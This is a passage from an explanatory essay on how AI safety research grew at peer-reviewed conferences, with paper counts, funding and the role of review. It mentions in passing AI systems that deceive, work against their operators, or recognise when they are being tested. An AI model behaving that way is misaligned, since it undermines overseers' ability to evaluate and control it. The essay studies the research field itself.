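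Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-organised three of the early workshops as a doctoral student, has co-chaired AAAI's alignment track every year. His co-chairs in 2025 were Bengio, two researchers from Anthropic and one from MIT. In that year's call, AAAI listed superintelligence as a topic and said it wanted alignment questions to stand "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". The review criteria include whether a paper addresses a central problem of alignment and engages with the field's literature. In 2016, by contrast, nobody had told NIPS reviewers to give credit for relevance to alignment, and one reviewer of the CIRL paper asked for real-world scenarios.

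The track's papers appear in the AAAI proceedings, and those from the first year filled 586 pages, according to AAAI (2025). Not all are about long-term safety. dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* lists 106 papers in the second year's track. Two, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, are about scalable oversight, and another is about testing whether language models can deceive. Others are about diagnosing melanoma, grading language models on Chinese essays and attacking programs that predict share prices. No title mentions superintelligence or corrigibility, although AAAI (2025) offered both as keywords.

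AAAI lists alignment as one of the three technical tracks for its next conference, in Montréal in February 2027. In the call for papers, AAAI (2026) replaced superintelligence with "recursive self-improvement and automated AI research". AAAI asks how people can oversee systems that do AI research and how they would notice that the oversight was failing. In 2009, an AAAI panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen.

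The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), whose president is Stuart Russell according to Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, now also runs a separate conference. It first met in Paris in February 2025, and participants were invited based on a statement of interest or an abstract, according to civictech.guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. The second meeting, a year later, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026). It also had peer-reviewed papers, which AAAI Press prepares for publication in the same way as other proceedings.

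### How many safety papers are there?

Any count depends on what qualifies as safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the leading research repositories.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives the most detailed count. It used a language model to classify 55,794 accepted papers by title and abstract. It counted work on misalignment and on the risks of the most advanced models, and put fairness, truthfulness and general reliability in other categories.

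| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The growth of the conferences explains little of the rise in safety papers. If safety had kept its 2019 share, there would have been about 40 safety papers in 2026. The share matters more than the raw number because AI publishing has grown so much. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that five leading conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024.

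Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found a very similar rise at ten conferences on machine learning, language and ethics, from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025. Both counts relied on language models and used much the same categories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their methods had differed more.

Other definitions of safety research give different figures. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* used a very broad one and estimated that about 45,000 safety articles came out between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. Roytburg and Miller combined keywords with a language model and found 2,874 papers purely about safety among the 102,329 they collected for 2020–2025, or 2.8 per cent. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counted papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences, which rose by 29 per cent between 2023 and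 2024, while safety papers in the table more than tripled.

None of these studies measured long-term safety separately. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the table, 657 are on interpretability and 457 on alignment training, and much of that work is useful for today's products. A much stricter count would include only scalable oversight, dangerous capabilities, monitoring, deception, control, the theory of agents, and models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. That leaves 347 papers, or 0.6 per cent of all papers the three conferences accepted. This count is probably too strict, because some researchers study interpretability for the sake of long-term safety. The true share for the whole period is probably between 0.6 and 4.2 per cent.

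### The workshops and their networks

No organiser seems to have published a detailed account of what the early workshops changed, so the evidence is mostly programmes and paper counts. If the workshops had been the main cause of the growth in safety papers, the number of papers should have multiplied soon after 2017, and people connected with the field's early organisations should have written a large share of them.

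Safety papers did not pass 1 per cent of the papers counted until 2023. The count also recorded which papers had links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The proportion of safety papers with such a link fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of the 954 with retrievable text, or 16 per cent, in 2026. The list is not a register of workshop participants, and the search missed an estimated tenth of affiliations, though that is too few to reverse the trend.

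Some influence would not appear in such links. A researcher outside the network may have learned about reward models from the NIPS paper by Christiano and colleagues, and a good deal of later work on alignment training builds on that method. But that paper was in the main track, and "scalable oversight", now an AAAI keyword, comes from the preprint "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Readers would have had access to both papers without the workshops.

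The later roles of people involved in the workshops are stronger evidence. Besides Hadfield-Menell at AAAI and Russell at IASEAI, Toby Walsh edited the Austin workshop's papers and ten years later co-edited the AAAI proceedings that contained the first alignment track. Sven Koenig, a co-editor in Phoenix, co-edited the 2026 proceedings. Krakovna and Weller took their experience to ICLR, and Mallah took his to AAAI and IJCAI. This does not prove that the workshops led to these roles, since Russell and Koenig were prominent before 2015, and Hadfield-Menell's main-track papers probably helped his career more than organising did. Still, the workshops gave several of these people practice in running safety events at mainstream conferences, which was useful when AAAI wanted an alignment track.

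MIRI's own kind of research, the theory of agents, gained much less and accounts for only 27 of the 2,328 papers.

### Money and company safety teams

Funders cannot have paid directly for most of the papers behind the growth, because many more papers would then acknowledge them. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, about 5 per cent, and the Future of Life Institute in eight. Roughly 600 papers, a quarter of the total, have a verified link to any organisation or funder on the list. Grants may have mattered more at the start, when a handful of funded researchers could make up half the field. They may also have paid to train people who later published without mentioning a funder.

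MATS, a training fellowship in AI safety, was the leading organisation on 48 papers, and the Montreal research institute Mila on 46, each a small share of the total.

Company safety teams are a more plausible cause than grants, because companies had the most advanced models and employed several people from the early events. Members of these teams made up half of the ICLR 2019 organising committee. But Google DeepMind had authors on only 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper had authors from two of these companies, that is a tenth of the total. The companies probably had a larger indirect effect, because they released the language models that other people then studied.

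### More capable AI

If the advance of AI itself was the main cause, safety research should have grown fastest after capable language models became widely available, at all the conferences at once, and largely among newcomers. All three happened. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and safety's share of papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, a delay that left time for research and review. The three conferences had similar shares. The topics also changed. Interpretability overtook resistance to adversarial attack in 2023, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities and studies of deception grew from almost none. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, found growth since 2016 and also attributed it partly to deep learning.

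The table may be missing some older work on reliability, because few papers from before the most advanced models existed will fit a definition based on those models. This makes the timing a little less conclusive. Yet ETO's much broader definition also produced an unusually large jump in 2023.

More capable AI is therefore the best explanation for the number of papers. It explains less well why researchers organised the subject around alignment and scalable oversight, or why conferences were ready to accept work on it. In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, most researchers already wanted safety to have higher priority before ChatGPT was released. The early papers and events may have helped to make researchers receptive. Without those papers and events, researchers would almost certainly still have studied misbehaving chatbots in 2023, perhaps under different names and with a slower start.

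### What did peer review add?

A sceptic could reply that a place in peer review mattered little, because a lot of influential safety work still appears elsewhere. The conference count's compilers acknowledge that much safety research consists of preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. Some prominent subjects are almost absent from the proceedings. The count includes nine papers on AI control, which means using a system safely even if it may be working against its operators, and two on the welfare of AI systems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) had to search company websites for papers, and still could not include research the companies had not released.

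Research can also enter policy debates before it has been peer reviewed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examined the research cited in public comments on AI regulation. Preprints made up 41.9 per cent of 4,451 citations to research articles. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5 per cent later passed peer review, though recent ones had had little time to do so. The study covers AI research in general, but it suggests that a safety researcher who wants to influence regulation does not need to publish at a conference first.

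Peer review caught some problems but missed others. NIPS reviewers pressed Hadfield-Menell and colleagues about an unclear proof, while UAI reviewers missed faults in the paper on the grain of truth problem. Peer review probably helped more by making safety a practical choice for academics. A doctoral student needs main-track papers to get a university job, and few supervisors would recommend a subject on which students could publish only forum posts. The large share of papers from outside the established organisations fits this explanation, although nobody seems to have asked those authors why they chose the subject.

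Reviewers may also have favoured work that is easy to score. Silva found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics and only 11 per cent mentioned harms that affect society directly. Only eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva regards the field's growth as a problem for this reason. Automated tests also reveal little about a system that can recognise when it is being tested.

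The value of review is changing as AI writes and assesses more papers. In October 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science surveys and position papers that had not passed peer review, after a surge of AI-generated submissions. AAAI's main track now adds an AI-generated review to the human ones, though it does not decide the outcome. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models what could go wrong if AI reviewers did decide. Suppose the AI is wrong about some question, and a summary of the literature adopts whatever most papers say. The summary stays correct as long as the share of papers that merely repeat the AI is below

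1 − 1 / [q × (1 + r)]

where q is the chance that a carefully researched paper is right, and r is the chance that review accepts a paper that disagrees with the AI. If q is 0.8 and a preprint server posts everything, r is 1 and the limit is 37.5 per cent. If review rejects half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to about 17 per cent. The model suggests keeping preprints alongside review, so that readers can see which papers somebody has checked without losing the ones that reviewers turned down. That matters especially for research on whether AI systems are safe, where an AI reviewer would be assessing criticism of systems like itself.
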